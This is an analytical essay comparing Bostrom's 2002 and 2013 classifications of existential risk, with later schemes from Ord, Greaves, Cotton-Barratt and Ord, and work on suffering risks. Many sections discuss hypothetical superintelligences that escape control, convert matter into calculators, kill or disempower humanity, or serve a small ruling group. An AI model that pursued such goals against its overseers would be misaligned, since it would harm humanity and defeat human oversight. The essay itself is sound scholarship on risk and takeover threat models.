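The 2013 classification makes it easier to see that one cause can have several results. War can lead to human extinction or unrecovered collapse, and Bostrom also mentions war between major powers as a possible cause of ephemeral realization after maturity. A war that broke out unexpectedly in a mature and previously secure civilization could cause subsequent ruination. It is therefore better to ask how likely each outcome is if a war happens than to ask which class war belongs to.

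The new scheme also does not need entries for "something unforeseen". Bostrom needed four of them in 2002 because no list of causes can be complete. A danger nobody has imagined would still lead to one of the new scheme's outcomes, or to none of them if humanity recovered.

But Bostrom dropped the rankings in the 2013 paper. His 2002 order had given critics something definite to dispute. A reader comparing asteroids with engineered germs in the 2013 paper learns that extinction from natural dangers is extremely unlikely within a century and that biotechnology may pose significant risks, but Bostrom does not rank the risks within either group.

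People who have to prevent disasters, such as those in charge of vaccine budgets, also get more help from a list of causes than from a category such as human extinction. In 2002 Bostrom recommended speeding up work on vaccines, antibacterial and antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delaying biological weapons as much as possible. He could be this specific because he had gone through the dangers one technology at a time.

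The examples also made the old scheme easy to explain, which may be why Moore used it three years after Bostrom had replaced it. Moore gives a few dangers under each heading, much as Bostrom had. Even with these examples, Moore misdescribes whimpers, calling them "essentially the best-case existential threat scenarios" and reporting that Bostrom was unsure whether they were existential threats at all, since using up a galaxy's resources after millions of years might be a fairly good outcome. Bostrom had explicitly said that such an ending was not a whimper.

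### Collapse, recovery and priorities

Between the two papers, Bostrom became more confident that civilization would recover from a collapse. In 2002 he wrote that it was "not completely certain" that modern civilization would arise again if it collapsed. In 2013 he thought one might expect people to rebuild eventually, even after a global nuclear war caused a complete collapse, so anyone who considered a permanent collapse plausible had to explain why recovery would fail. He had already taken much the same view in *The Future of Humanity* in 2009.

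He gave no evidence for this expectation in 2013, and the easily reached coal and oil were still depleted. The expectation matters a great deal for nuclear war, because unrecovered collapse differs from human extinction in leaving survivors. If survivors nearly always rebuild, most nuclear wars would be appalling but not existential catastrophes. The new classes do not imply this, since someone who expected half of all collapses to be permanent could use the same classes and make nuclear war a top priority.

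Some signs suggest that Bostrom's priorities changed. In 2013 he worried that research money would go to relatively minor risks that established disciplines found easy to study. He named five areas as far more important: machine superintelligence, advanced nanotechnology, totalitarianism, risks related to the simulation hypothesis, and future advances in synthetic biology. Four of these closely match four of the top five bangs of 2002. The other bang in the 2002 top five was nuclear war, which the 2013 list replaces with totalitarianism.

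This suggests, but does not prove, that Bostrom had come to think nuclear war unimportant. He was discussing gaps in research, and he had written in 2002 that nuclear war already had a vast literature to which he had nothing to add. The greater prominence of totalitarianism is also a smaller change than it looks, because in 2002 he already took shrieks seriously and counted a repressive world regime among them.

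In a note, Bostrom cited two estimates to support the range he gave as typical for total existential risk this century, 10 to 20 per cent, but both cover only extinction, one of his four new classes. An informal poll, mostly of academic experts, gave a median estimate of 19 per cent for human extinction by the end of the century. The British government's Stern Review on climate change assumed an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, or about 9.5 per cent over a hundred years. If these figures are right about extinction, the total for all four classes should be higher, because it also includes any chance of permanent tyranny or a collapse without recovery.

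## Where each scheme put artificial intelligence

In 2002 Bostrom listed artificial intelligence under bangs, shrieks and whimpers, and he discussed it in a note to the crunches. In 2013 he gave several examples of machines under flawed realization and none under human extinction. Taken literally, his 2013 definitions imply that a machine could kill every human being without causing human extinction, because the machine would count as "humanity".

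### Machines in the 2002 lists

Badly programmed superintelligence was fourth in the list of bangs. Bostrom thought people might mistakenly give the first superintelligence goals that led it to annihilate humankind. In his example, someone asks the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked.

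He described the mistake as raising a subgoal to the status of a "supergoal". People usually want the answer to a mathematical problem for the sake of something else, so they would not give their lives for it. A machine whose overriding goal is the answer has no such limit, and it can be deadly without being hostile. Bostrom's better-known example, which *the misfit prodigy* retells in an account of his career, is a system tasked with improving a paperclip factory's output. It converts the Earth, and then more and more of space, into "paperclip manufacturing facilities".

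In the 2002 entry, Bostrom assumed that the machine's intellectual advantage would give it the power to do such things. He did not defend this assumption there, but referred readers to a 2001 work by Eliezer Yudkowsky on "Friendly AI". In a note, he said that the idea of robots of roughly human ability exterminating people in a conventional war was common in the mass media, but he put the chance of it happening at "extremely small". He attached this note to the shrieks, even though an extermination would be a bang.

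Three of the four shrieks can involve a superintelligent mind. The first is takeover by an upload, which Bostrom introduced by supposing that uploads arrive before human-level artificial intelligence. He added that a world run for one selfish upload could be "worse than worthless".

The next shriek is flawed superintelligence, in which a badly programmed machine takes over and carries out the faulty goals it was given. Bostrom gave it a single sentence and did not explain how it differs from the fourth bang. Presumably the machine in the bang kills everyone, while the machine in the shriek creates a posthuman world that lacks most of the good, though one machine could easily do both.

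The remaining shriek is the repressive global regime, which a small group might establish by controlling the first superintelligence and choosing its goals. If the machine became powerful suddenly, the future might reflect only the "idiosyncratic values" of its owners or designers. This could happen without any programming error, since the machine would be doing what its owners wanted. Bostrom therefore said that whether the outcome was a shriek would depend on their values.

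Machine minds also drive the main whimper, in which competition among fast-copying minds removes whatever people value but the economy does not reward.

### The note that says "whimper"

None of the named crunches involves a machine. In a note to the catch-all entry, Bostrom considered a badly programmed superintelligence that decided to hold humanity back indefinitely, and called it "questionable" whether this could count as a whimper. The machine would have to be so limited that it was not itself a form of posthumanity. Otherwise, he wrote, the outcome would be a shriek.

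"Whimper" is almost certainly a slip for "crunch". The note is in the list of crunches and describes a case in which human life continues without ever becoming posthuman, which is what a crunch requires. A whimper requires a posthuman civilization to have arisen.

The slip goes back to the original publication, since the journal text also says "whimper". The version on Bostrom's website keeps the word, though it corrects some other errors. For example, it changes the yield of the Hiroshima bomb from 2 kilotons to about 16.

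With the word corrected, the note suggests that Bostrom would count a superintelligence as a form of posthumanity, even if programmers had built it from scratch, unless it was very limited. His definition of posthumanity leaves this unclear because it refers to a society of enhanced beings "that we might one day be able to become", and humans would not become a machine built from scratch.

### Why Bostrom wanted superintelligence early

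Bostrom also thought that superintelligence could protect people from other dangers. He recommended what he called differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies safer. He thought superintelligence was particularly worth promoting and wrote that "getting superintelligence early is desirable".

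Bostrom had two main reasons for wanting superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology. A superintelligence could advise people on policy, and it could speed up progress in nanotechnology, which would shorten the dangerous period between the first self-replicating robots and an adequate defence against them. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. He allowed one main exception. If it was important to reach superintelligence by uploading human minds instead of programming artificial ones, nanotechnology should perhaps come first, because it would make uploading much easier.

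The argument depends on his claim that people will have to face the dangers of superintelligence "at some point no matter what". Even if that is true, the dangers might be smaller if superintelligence arrives later. Suppose instead that superintelligence has the same 10 per cent chance of ruining the future whenever it arrives, and that nanotechnology has a 10 per cent chance if it comes first but only 2 per cent if a superintelligence is already there to help. In that case, the chance of surviving both is 88.2 per cent with superintelligence first and 81 per cent with nanotechnology first, so Bostrom's order is better.

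If the extra time allows researchers to reduce the danger from superintelligence to 1 per cent, the chance of surviving both technologies with nanotechnology first rises to 89.1 per cent, slightly better than with Bostrom's order, which puts superintelligence first. Bostrom compared the two technologies by how much each would help with the other. He did not estimate how much safer superintelligence might become if people had longer to prepare for it.

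### The 2013 examples

By 2013 Bostrom had a more precise idea of how a world full of capable machines could be a failure. One of his categories was unconsummated realization, in which humanity has mature technology but uses it poorly. His first example was the future he had described in 2004, in which unconscious machines replace people. He now called that world "in a relevant sense uninhabited", however wealthy it might be.

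Bostrom then described less extreme cases. Consciousness might survive, but in much smaller amounts than a better use of resources would have produced. Or a vast number of minds might exist but be far less happy than they could have been. People could bring about either case by building the machines they wanted without understanding consciousness or happiness well enough, even if no machine disobeyed anyone or had a badly programmed goal.

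Bostrom used competition among machine minds to illustrate ephemeral realization, in which a good start is bound to decay. He cited Robin Hanson's 1994 essay on what might happen if uploads came first. This competition resembles the whimpers in his 2002 scheme.

Bostrom did not treat the replacement of humans by machines as bad in itself. He included "entirely artificial types of sentient, superintelligent minds" among the things a mature civilization could presumably build. In his view, a future full of such minds could be one of the best available if they lived well.

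Some of the 2002 entries do not reappear by name. The table gives the most likely place for each under the 2013 definitions. Asterisks again mark Bostrom's own placements.

| Danger | 2002 class | 2013 class |
|---|---|---|
| Badly programmed superintelligence kills humankind | Bang | Flawed realization or human extinction |
| Flawed superintelligence takes over | Shriek | Flawed realization |
| One upload takes over | Shriek | Flawed realization |
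| A small group rules through the first superintelligence | Shriek | Flawed realization |
| Superintelligence holds humanity back | Crunch or shriek | Flawed realization or plateauing |
| Wasteful competition among machine minds | Whimper | Ephemeral realization* |
| Unconscious machines replace people | Whimper, if it happens through competition | Unconsummated realization* |

Only the first row appears to involve a large change. The reason lies in what Bostrom meant by "humanity".

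### When a machine counts as humanity

Three of his 2013 definitions combine to produce the strange result:

1. "Humanity" covers any intelligent life that originates on Earth, and people would build the machine on Earth.
2. A superintelligence could presumably develop language, science, technology and culture, which is Bostrom's test of intelligence.
3. In a note, Bostrom wrote that a sufficiently powerful "superintelligent-machine civilization" would already count as technologically mature.

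If the calculating machine kills everyone and then spreads through space, the outcome is a flawed realization, because the machine turns everything it reaches into calculators and realizes hardly any of the value that was possible. It is not human extinction or permanent stagnation, because by these definitions humanity has survived, in the form of the machine, and has reached technological maturity.

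A machine that spread across many stars would be at least close to a civilization. Signals between the stars would take years, so its distant parts would have to act on their own, as many agents with a shared body of knowledge. A machine that stayed in one building might not qualify, because it could be seen as a single machine with no culture.

A reader of the 2011 draft noticed that "humanity" would include an unfriendly artificial intelligence. The problem already existed in 2002, when Bostrom defined a bang as the sudden extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life. If machines can count as life, the calculating machine is such life, and its attack on humankind is not a bang as long as the machine survives. Under his note on crunches, the machine is probably also a form of posthumanity, so the outcome would be a shriek.

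The 2002 paper listed "badly programmed superintelligence" as the fourth bang and "flawed superintelligence" as a shriek. Both entries could describe the same event, so anyone adding up the entries might count it twice.

Bostrom does not seem to have noticed this in 2002. In his entry, he wrote that the machine might annihilate "humankind", and in the abstract he described existential risks as threats that could "cause our extinction or destroy the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life". Under that wording, a threat that could kill all humans is an existential risk, whatever survives them. He seems to have been thinking of humans when he wrote about extinction and of a wider group when he wrote about potential.

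The placement of a machine that kills people and expands changed less than the lists suggest. Bostrom listed it as a bang in 2002, but by his definitions it was a shriek. By the 2013 definitions it was a flawed realization, the class that corresponds to shrieks.

### The case for calling it extinction

A passage in the 2013 paper also supports the opposite reading. Bostrom wrote that a new intelligent species that might replace people on Earth would fill "the niche vacated by an extinct humanity", so he called humanity extinct even though intelligent life from Earth would exist again. He added that intelligence might be necessary for a good future but is not sufficient.

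The same reasoning seems to apply to machines. They could also replace an extinct humanity, and be intelligent without having anything else that people value. If an intelligent species descended from apes does not prevent human extinction, it is hard to see why intelligent machines would.

A new species would take millions of years to evolve, and during that time Earth would have no intelligent life. Earth-originating intelligent life would have died out, even if it later began again. With the machine there is no such gap, because it already exists when it kills the last person. The remarks about successor species are therefore compatible with the literal reading, although Bostrom did not mention the gap.

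Bostrom came closer to settling the matter with his example of unconscious machines that replace biological intelligence. He classed it as a flawed realization, but it would count as human extinction if humanity died with the last biological mind, before reaching maturity. A defender of the opposite reading can reply that he did not say how the replacement happened. People might have gradually turned themselves into machines without noticing that they were losing consciousness. In that case humanity changed into something else, whereas the calculating machine wiped it out.

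Nothing in the definitions refers to violence, consent or descent, so they don't support that distinction. It is still attractive, and it fits Bostrom's view that a species may transform itself without disaster. The literal reading fits the text better, even if the opposite reading is closer to what most people mean by extinction. Bostrom could have avoided the confusion by giving the class another name, since "human extinction" suggests the death of all human beings.

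The choice of reading can also affect the total risk. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a superintelligence kills everyone. This consists of a 2 per cent chance that the machine then soon breaks down, a 6 per cent chance that it spreads and creates nothing of value, and a 2 per cent chance that it creates a flourishing civilization of conscious machines.

| | Human extinction | Flawed realization | No existential catastrophe |
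|---|---|---|---|
| Machines count as humanity | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Only people and their descendants count | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The total risk from this source is 8 per cent on the literal reading and 10 per cent on the other. The difference comes entirely from futures in which the machines flourish.

The poll that Bostrom cited asked about human extinction, so respondents who feared that a machine would kill everyone had good reason to include that possibility. Someone who took their answers as an estimate for Bostrom's first class and then added a separate figure for flawed realization could count the risk from such a machine twice.

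### Can the killers be the survivors?

In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Torres used a hypothetical case to argue that the 2002 definition is flawed. Someone uploads the mind of a religious extremist, and the upload makes many copies of itself. The copies think much faster than people, improve themselves until they are superintelligent, and destroy humanity because of their beliefs. They then colonise the cosmos, develop advanced technology and live happily.

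If every human died violently but intelligent life from Earth survived and realized its potential, at least as transhumanists understand it, no existential catastrophe would have occurred under the 2002 definition. Torres called this the "Problem of Bad Extinction" and remarked that the project of Friendly AI would be pointless if such an outcome were acceptable.

The 2013 scheme has the same problem. Humanity in the wide sense reaches maturity, its future is not dismally flawed, and nothing later ruins it. The word "desirable" in the newer definition resolves this only for someone who thinks that this civilization's origin or fanatical beliefs make its future a poor one.

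Torres suggested that the definition should refer to the current population "or any future population that we care about". People do not want the extremist's copies to replace them, so the massacre would count as an existential catastrophe. Replacement by a wise species descended from humans would not count, because people would be glad to have such descendants. The drawback is that the answer depends on whom people care about. If the public became very fond of machines, the same massacre might no longer count as an existential catastrophe.

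In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) argued that what makes humans special, from an impartial point of view, is their intelligence and their high degree of sentience, or capacity for well-being. If artificial intelligence with both qualities replaced *Homo sapiens*, she wrote, that "need not be a catastrophe". She therefore added "sentient" to the usual formula, so that extinction means the premature end of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

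One of Bostrom's examples, the replacement of everyone by unconscious machines, would be extinction under Greaves's wording but is a flawed realization under his. Replacement by conscious machines would still not count as extinction. Her version seems better at putting the line where the loss occurs, but it requires people to know which machines are conscious, and a machine might behave exactly the same whether it was or not.

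Greaves also noted that machines without sentience might kill everyone and then create many other beings who lived very well. She thought this need not be an existential catastrophe either. On her account, what matters most is that many beings with good lives exist throughout the long future, and the nature of whoever creates them matters less.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a machine could be one of us. Sauchelli's *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* compared two theories of what people are. According to animalism, each person is a living human organism. On this view, a machine without a biological body could never be one of us, so its survival would not prevent our extinction. According to the psychological approach, each person is a mind, and some versions allow minds to exist in non-biological materials. On those versions, a machine with the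 right kind of consciousness, memory and character might count as one of us.

Whether humanity could survive as an upload depends on the theory of personal identity. If one upload killed everyone else, an animalist would say that humanity was extinct, while someone who accepted the psychological approach could say that one person had survived. Bostrom's account of uploading, in which memories, values and consciousness carry over, fits much better with the psychological approach.

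Sauchelli pointed out that animalism has its own difficulties. If the environment deteriorated and people could survive only by gradually replacing everything except their brains with artificial parts, a strict animalist would have to call this extinction, even if everybody kept their memories and friendships. A good definition has to include such descendants but exclude a dangerous machine.

Sauchelli reported that the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns defined humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing", partly because people may care that beings with human bodies continue to exist and achieve things. He replied that this preference needs a better justification before it can guide policy. He still doubted that current kinds of artificial intelligence could be one of us, because he was not convinced that the relevant kind of consciousness is possible in digital form.

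These writers disagree partly because they are answering different questions. One is whether humanity has ended, and another is whether the future has lost most of its value. The wrong done to the people who die is a separate matter. If the inhabitants of one country killed everyone else on Earth, humanity would survive and might eventually flourish, but nobody would think this excused the killing. The same is true if the killers are machines and philosophers decide that the machines are human. Calling an outcome a success in Bostrom's sense means only that the long-term future is not lost.

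### Three machines compared

The classes are easiest to compare on a fixed set of outcomes. In each outcome here, a superintelligence escapes control before people reach technological maturity.

| What the machine does | By the 2002 definitions | By the 2013 definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Kills everyone and expands through space | Shriek, though Bostrom listed the danger as a bang | Flawed realization, or human extinction if machines do not count as humanity |
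| Kills everyone and soon fails | Bang | Human extinction |
| Keeps people alive but powerless | Crunch or shriek | Flawed realization or plateauing |

The first row assumes that the machine creates little of value. If it builds a flourishing civilization instead, the outcome is not a catastrophe under either set of definitions, read literally. On the narrower reading of "humanity", however, the outcome is human extinction, and in 2013 Bostrom counted every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe.

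In the second, much simpler case, the machine releases a plague but depends on power stations that people operate. Everyone dies, the electricity fails within weeks, and no intelligent life is left, so nobody has to decide whether the machine was conscious or had a culture.

The timing of the failure can still change the class. If the machine runs for ten thousand years without reaching maturity and then stops, the end is not sudden enough to be a bang under the 2002 scheme. Under the 2013 scheme it is still human extinction, unless something had already made progress permanently impossible, in which case the outcome was already stagnation. If the machine reaches maturity, fills a galaxy with calculators and only then breaks down, the 2013 class is flawed realization, even though nothing is left alive.

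A less capable system would be easier to classify. As Sauchelli noted, artificial intelligence does not have to be superintelligent to threaten humanity. Software that could fly armed drones but could never develop science or a culture would not be intelligent by Bostrom's 2013 standard. If it killed everyone, the result would be classified as human extinction, even if the software kept flying the drones for centuries.

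In the third case, people survive, perhaps in comfort, but the machine makes every important decision. According to Bostrom's corrected note, the 2002 scheme classes this outcome as a crunch if the machine is too limited to count as posthuman and keeps people as they are, and as a shriek otherwise.

Under the 2013 definitions, a future controlled by a superintelligence does not easily count as stagnation. Suppose the machine forbids all research and keeps everyone at today's level of technology. If it could quickly invent and build everything that is feasible, then humanity in the wide sense is already mature, and the outcome is a flawed realization. The outcome is a plateau only if the machine lacks that ability, for instance because it can outwit people but has stopped improving far short of what is possible.

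Powerlessness alone does not count as a catastrophe under either scheme. People under a friendly superintelligence, one of Bostrom's examples of a singleton, might have little say over the long-term future and still have an excellent one. Someone who thinks self-government is essential to a good life would regard even that future as deeply flawed. The definitions do not settle this disagreement because they do not specify what is desirable.

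A flawed realization could also occur while people lived comfortably on Earth. If the machine looked after ten billion people very well but turned the rest of the reachable universe into calculators, then by Bostrom's accounting almost all of the possible value would be lost. The people might never know anything was wrong. The same would be true if they had gradually lost control to the machine.

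It would also be hard to know whether the loss was permanent. Greaves discussed the case of a worldwide dictatorship that artificial intelligence had helped to establish. Soon afterwards, observers might be nearly certain that it would last forever, but it might still collapse. If a catastrophe requires that most of the future's value is actually lost, they could not be sure that one had happened. People ruled by a machine would face the same uncertainty, though they would still have had strong reason to try to prevent its rule.

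### What happened to its priority

Artificial intelligence was fourth on Bostrom's list of ways to go extinct in 2002, but he did not mention it in his discussion of extinction in 2013. The rest of the later paper shows that he had not become less worried about it. He named machine intelligence, along with biotechnology and molecular nanotechnology, as a field whose advanced forms appeared to carry significant existential risks. He also put machine superintelligence first in a list of five important areas that researchers might neglect, though he did not say that the order meant anything.

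Moving a danger to flawed realization does not make it less serious in Bostrom's view, since he considered all four classes comparable. The new class also draws attention to dangers that a focus on extinction can hide. Engineers who made sure that a superintelligence never killed anyone would prevent the fourth "bang" on the 2002 list, but not a future of unconscious machines or one in which a few owners imposed their values on everyone else.

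Ranking artificial intelligence fourth among the bangs understated its danger, because that list covered only the chance of a bang. Bostrom also put machine minds near the top of the shrieks and the whimpers. He did not give a probability for each outcome, but suppose artificial intelligence had a 3 per cent chance of causing a bang, 4 per cent of causing a shriek and 2 per cent of causing a whimper, with no overlap. Its total would be 9 per cent. A nuclear war with a 5 per cent chance of causing a bang would rank above it among the bangs but below it overall, unless the war also had a high enough chance of causing a crunch.

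Some evidence suggests that Bostrom's concern about artificial intelligence grew. His 2002 entries on it were short, but his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, goes into great detail, according to IEET, about how people can prevent their "cognitive children" from killing them. He may have written at length because the subject is difficult or neglected, however, and not because he had raised his estimate of the danger.

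Bostrom's advice about speed is a clearer sign of change. In 2002 he wanted superintelligence early. In 2013 he wrote that humanity ultimately needed more technology, insight and coordination, but that it was "not clear that the shortest path to the goal is the best one". He thought some capabilities might doom any civilization that acquired them before it had enough insight and coordination. He did not say that superintelligence was one of them or withdraw his earlier recommendation, but anyone who thought it might be one would have a reason to want it developed later.

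## From four classes to three outcomes, and to fates worse than extinction

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom kept almost the same definition of existential risk, but he sorted the worst failures by how the machine goes wrong instead of using the four classes he had published a year earlier. In "perverse instantiation", a superintelligence achieves its goal in a way its makers never intended, for example by putting electrodes in people's brains when told to make them happy. In "infrastructure profusion", it turns vast amounts of matter into equipment for a modest goal, like the machine that converts the solar system into a calculator. In "mind crime", it creates conscious minds inside its own computations and mistreats them, perhaps to study human psychology.

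These failures can lead to different outcomes. The people with electrodes would probably be living in a flawed realization, and infrastructure profusion could kill everyone. Mind crime is harder to place because it could happen in an otherwise excellent future. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, observed that Bostrom's book was mainly about extinction, with some discussion of mind crime and other bad outcomes. Someone designing a machine would find Bostrom's list of failures more useful than his 2013 classes, since each failure needs a different precaution. But the list does not cover nuclear war or tyranny, so it could not replace the classes.

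### Catastrophe as a loss of expected value

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, two of Bostrom's Oxford colleagues, thought his definition needed changing. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), they imagined a totalitarian regime that rules the world for thousands of years until a supervolcano kills everyone. If only extinction counts as an existential catastrophe, the eruption is the catastrophe, even though the regime's takeover did nearly all the damage. Bostrom's definition handles this case well because the takeover permanently destroyed humanity's potential.

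His definition is harder to apply if there is a slight chance of escaping the regime. People have every reason to prevent such a regime, so it seems right to call it an existential catastrophe. But if they later escape and recover, the loss was not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that potential "isn't binary". They defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities.

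Suppose a flourishing future is worth 100, any other future is worth nothing, and humanity has an 80 per cent chance of flourishing. The expected value is 80. A regime then takes over and leaves a 5 per cent chance of escape, after which humanity's prospects would be as good as before. The expected value falls to 4, a loss of 95 per cent, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe. If better surveillance later removes any chance of escape, the expected value falls from 4 to zero, which is a second existential catastrophe.

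If people escape instead, the expected value rises from 4 back to 80. Cotton-Barratt and Ord called an event like this an "existential eucatastrophe", after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. They called the chance of one "existential hope", and suggested that the origin of life may have been an earlier example.

The new definition does not specify how large a "large fraction" must be. Greaves wrote that one might set the threshold at 90 per cent but that 50 would also be reasonable. If the regime left a 40 per cent chance of escape, the expected value would fall from 80 to 32. That is a loss of 60 per cent, so the takeover would be a catastrophe under the 50 per cent threshold but not under the 90 per cent one.

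Measuring expected value also changes how the 2013 classes work:

- **One history can contain several catastrophes.** If civilization collapses with little hope of recovery and an asteroid kills the survivors fifty thousand years later, both events can count. Nobody has to decide whether the case is "really" stagnation or extinction.
- **The probabilities no longer add up to one.** Humanity could suffer an existential catastrophe and still end up flourishing, so subtracting the chance of catastrophe from one no longer gives the chance of success.
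- **Some plateaus may drop out.** Progress could fade without any event that stopped it. Bostrom counted this as permanent stagnation, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought it more natural to reserve "catastrophe" for things that happen.
- **Slow losses are easy to miss.** If ten separate setbacks each remove 20 per cent of the expected value that remains, almost 90 per cent is gone, though no single setback was large.

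Greaves considered a version that avoids the last problem by comparing expected value at two times, however far apart. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought the definitions would usually coincide, and recommended the plainer term "extinction risk" wherever it was accurate.

### What "potential" could mean

Most writers still define existential catastrophe in terms of lost potential. Greaves tried several ways of making "potential" precise and found that the plausible one leads back to expected value.

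If humanity's potential means the value of the best future that is still possible, almost nothing reduces it, because almost nothing becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle recreate everyone. A dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown would not reduce humanity's potential at all, because the best future would still be possible.

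Another possibility is to measure potential by how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could. Greaves rejected this, since many catastrophes are catastrophic because people will not act well. A world dictatorship might end tomorrow if everybody cooperated against it, but it is still a catastrophe if they never will. Once potential takes account of what is likely to happen, it amounts to expected value, and Greaves thought it less confusing to call it that.

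This would settle one of the awkward cases in the 2013 paper, the miserable population that has mature technology but never uses it. Bostrom's definition of flawed realization depends on whether anyone could feasibly fix the situation. An expected-value measure would count the case as a catastrophe if an event left people very unlikely to fix it. The drawback is that "potential" would lose its everyday meaning, in which a talented person who never practises still has potential.

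A definition based on expected value must also specify which probabilities to use. In a case that Greaves called "Secret lock-in", advanced artificial intelligence has made a world dictatorship permanent, but only its inner circle knows, so the public still reasonably hopes to overthrow it. Suppose the public's evidence supports a 10 per cent chance that the regime is permanent, and that the future is worth nothing if it is permanent and 80 if it isn't. The expected value is then 72, and it drops to zero when people discover the truth. A careless definition would count this discovery as an existential catastrophe, even though only people's knowledge changed.

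Cotton-Barratt and Ord avoided this by using objective probabilities, under which the chance of escape was already gone before anyone found out. Greaves preferred probabilities based on the available evidence, combined with a test called counterfactual imaging. The test measures the difference an event would make, holding fixed everything the event does not cause. Discovering the lock-in does not cause it, so on this test the discovery is only bad news and the expected value stays at 72.

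Greaves also considered a definition based on what actually happens. Suppose somebody helps a stranger across the road and, through a long series of accidents, this leads to a permanent tyranny a century later. Under this definition, helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe. Greaves pointed out that this strange-sounding result does little harm, since nobody could have foreseen the tyranny and staying at home might have been equally disastrous.

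Greaves prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value. The baseline for measuring that fraction is a scenario in which everyone dies at once and without pain. This definition works well for deciding what to prevent, because people have to decide before they know how things will turn out, but it is less helpful for describing the result. A 95 per cent loss of expected value could be a ruined planet or a prosperous tyranny, so people still need a separate classification of outcomes.

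### Ord's three outcomes

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, provided a simpler one. His definition of an existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He left out Bostrom's separate reference to extinction because, as Greaves explains, a humanity that goes extinct has lost its potential anyway. He then sorted catastrophes by the kind of future that humanity gets locked into:

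- *Extinction* is a world without humans.
- *Unrecoverable collapse* is a world without civilization.
- *Unrecoverable dystopia* is a future in which civilization survives but is permanently stuck in a "terrible form, with little or no value".

Technological maturity has gone from the classification. A reader can sort most cases by asking whether anyone is left and whether they still have a civilization, without knowing the limits of possible technology. The 2013 classes correspond to Ord's only roughly:

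| 2013 class | Ord's outcome |
|---|---|
| Human extinction | Extinction |
| Unrecovered collapse | Unrecoverable collapse |
| Recurrent collapse | No clear place, though it would end in extinction |
| Plateauing | Unrecoverable dystopia, if the plateau is bad enough |
| Flawed realization | Unrecoverable dystopia, or extinction if nobody is left |
| Subsequent ruination | Any of the three |

Ord's classification improves most on the 2013 scheme in its treatment of tyranny. The 2013 scheme classed a permanent world dictatorship as a plateau or a flawed realization, depending on whether technology had matured. Ord classes it as a dystopia in both cases. He also didn't need a separate class for good futures that go wrong after technological maturity, because he counts a collapse as the same outcome whenever it happens.

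A comfortable plateau is harder to classify. A peaceful society that stays on Earth for a billion years is not "terrible" in any ordinary sense, but it would realize only a tiny part of what Bostrom thought possible. It is a dystopia if "little value" means little compared with what might have been, but not if it means that life there is hardly worth living. Bostrom's word "plateauing" describes the case without suggesting that its inhabitants are miserable.

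Ord further divided dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. In an *undesired* dystopia, nobody does, but competition or some other pressure keeps everyone trapped. In an *enforced* dystopia, some people want it and impose it on the rest. The EA Forum wiki gives George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as the best-known fictional example and suggests North Korea as a real one, though the North Korean regime rules only one country and so would not be an existential catastrophe even if it lasted for ever. In a *desired* dystopia, most or all of the inhabitants want it. Ord's examples include a world that gives up technological progress altogether and one in which people deliberately replace themselves with machines that cannot feel.

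This division groups cases differently from Bostrom's subclasses and is often more useful. A race to colonise space that leaves every faction worse off would be an undesired dystopia, and the remedy would be better coordination. An enforced dystopia calls for limits on power, and a desired one for better moral judgement, since nobody inside it is trying to get out. Bostrom's genie, which grants humanity a future that only looks desirable, would produce a desired dystopia.

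Ord counted unaligned artificial intelligence among the causes of catastrophe and gave it no class of its own. He noted that a machine takeover could leave people alive in a flawed or dystopian future instead of killing everyone. If it did kill everyone, the phrase "a world without humans" suggests that the outcome would count as extinction, as most readers would expect. But Ord used "humanity" as shorthand for something broader than *Homo sapiens*, so his scheme does not settle the dispute about whether machines can be our successors.

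### Suffering on an astronomical scale

Ord's worst class covers worlds with little or no value, and Bostrom defines flawed realization by how little of the possible value people achieve. Neither description distinguishes an empty future from one that is much worse than empty.

Bostrom had noticed this possibility. In the 2013 note that extended his grid to "cosmic" scope, he also allowed for "hellish" severity, though he left the new boxes empty. "Hellish" described states that are much worse than death according to some theories of value, such as horrible incurable diseases.

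Sotala and Gloor, who worked at the Foundational Research Institute in Berlin, put something in them. They used a small version of the grid with Bostrom's older word, "terminal":

| | Endurable | Terminal | Hellish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | thinning of the ozone layer | extinction | a global "hellscape" |
| Personal | a stolen car | death | extended torture followed by death |

They cited a survey in which most of the severely ill hospital patients said that being unable to get out of bed, or depending on a feeding tube, would be worse than death. People's predictions about such conditions may be wrong, but some people choose euthanasia where it is legal. If living can be worse than dying, then a civilization's survival can presumably also be worse than its extinction.

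A suffering risk, or s-risk, is the risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. Sotala and Gloor distinguished three kinds of outcome:

1. In an *astronomical suffering outcome*, a fraction of the population suffers terribly at some point, and the population is so large that this exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history.
2. In a *net suffering outcome*, people whose lives are mostly suffering outnumber those whose lives are mostly happy at some point.
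3. In a *pan-generational net suffering outcome*, they outnumber them across everyone who will ever live.

Someone who adds up happiness and suffering might accept the first or second of these prospects if it led to much more happiness later, but would always want to avoid the third. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can compensate for torture would reject all three.

Daniel (2017), in *S-risks*, also started from the grid and put s-risks in the corner with the greatest possible scope and severity. He used "cosmic" a little differently from Bostrom, who had in mind an event that would stop intelligent or self-aware life from arising anywhere within reach. Daniel was concerned about what sentient beings throughout the universe might endure.

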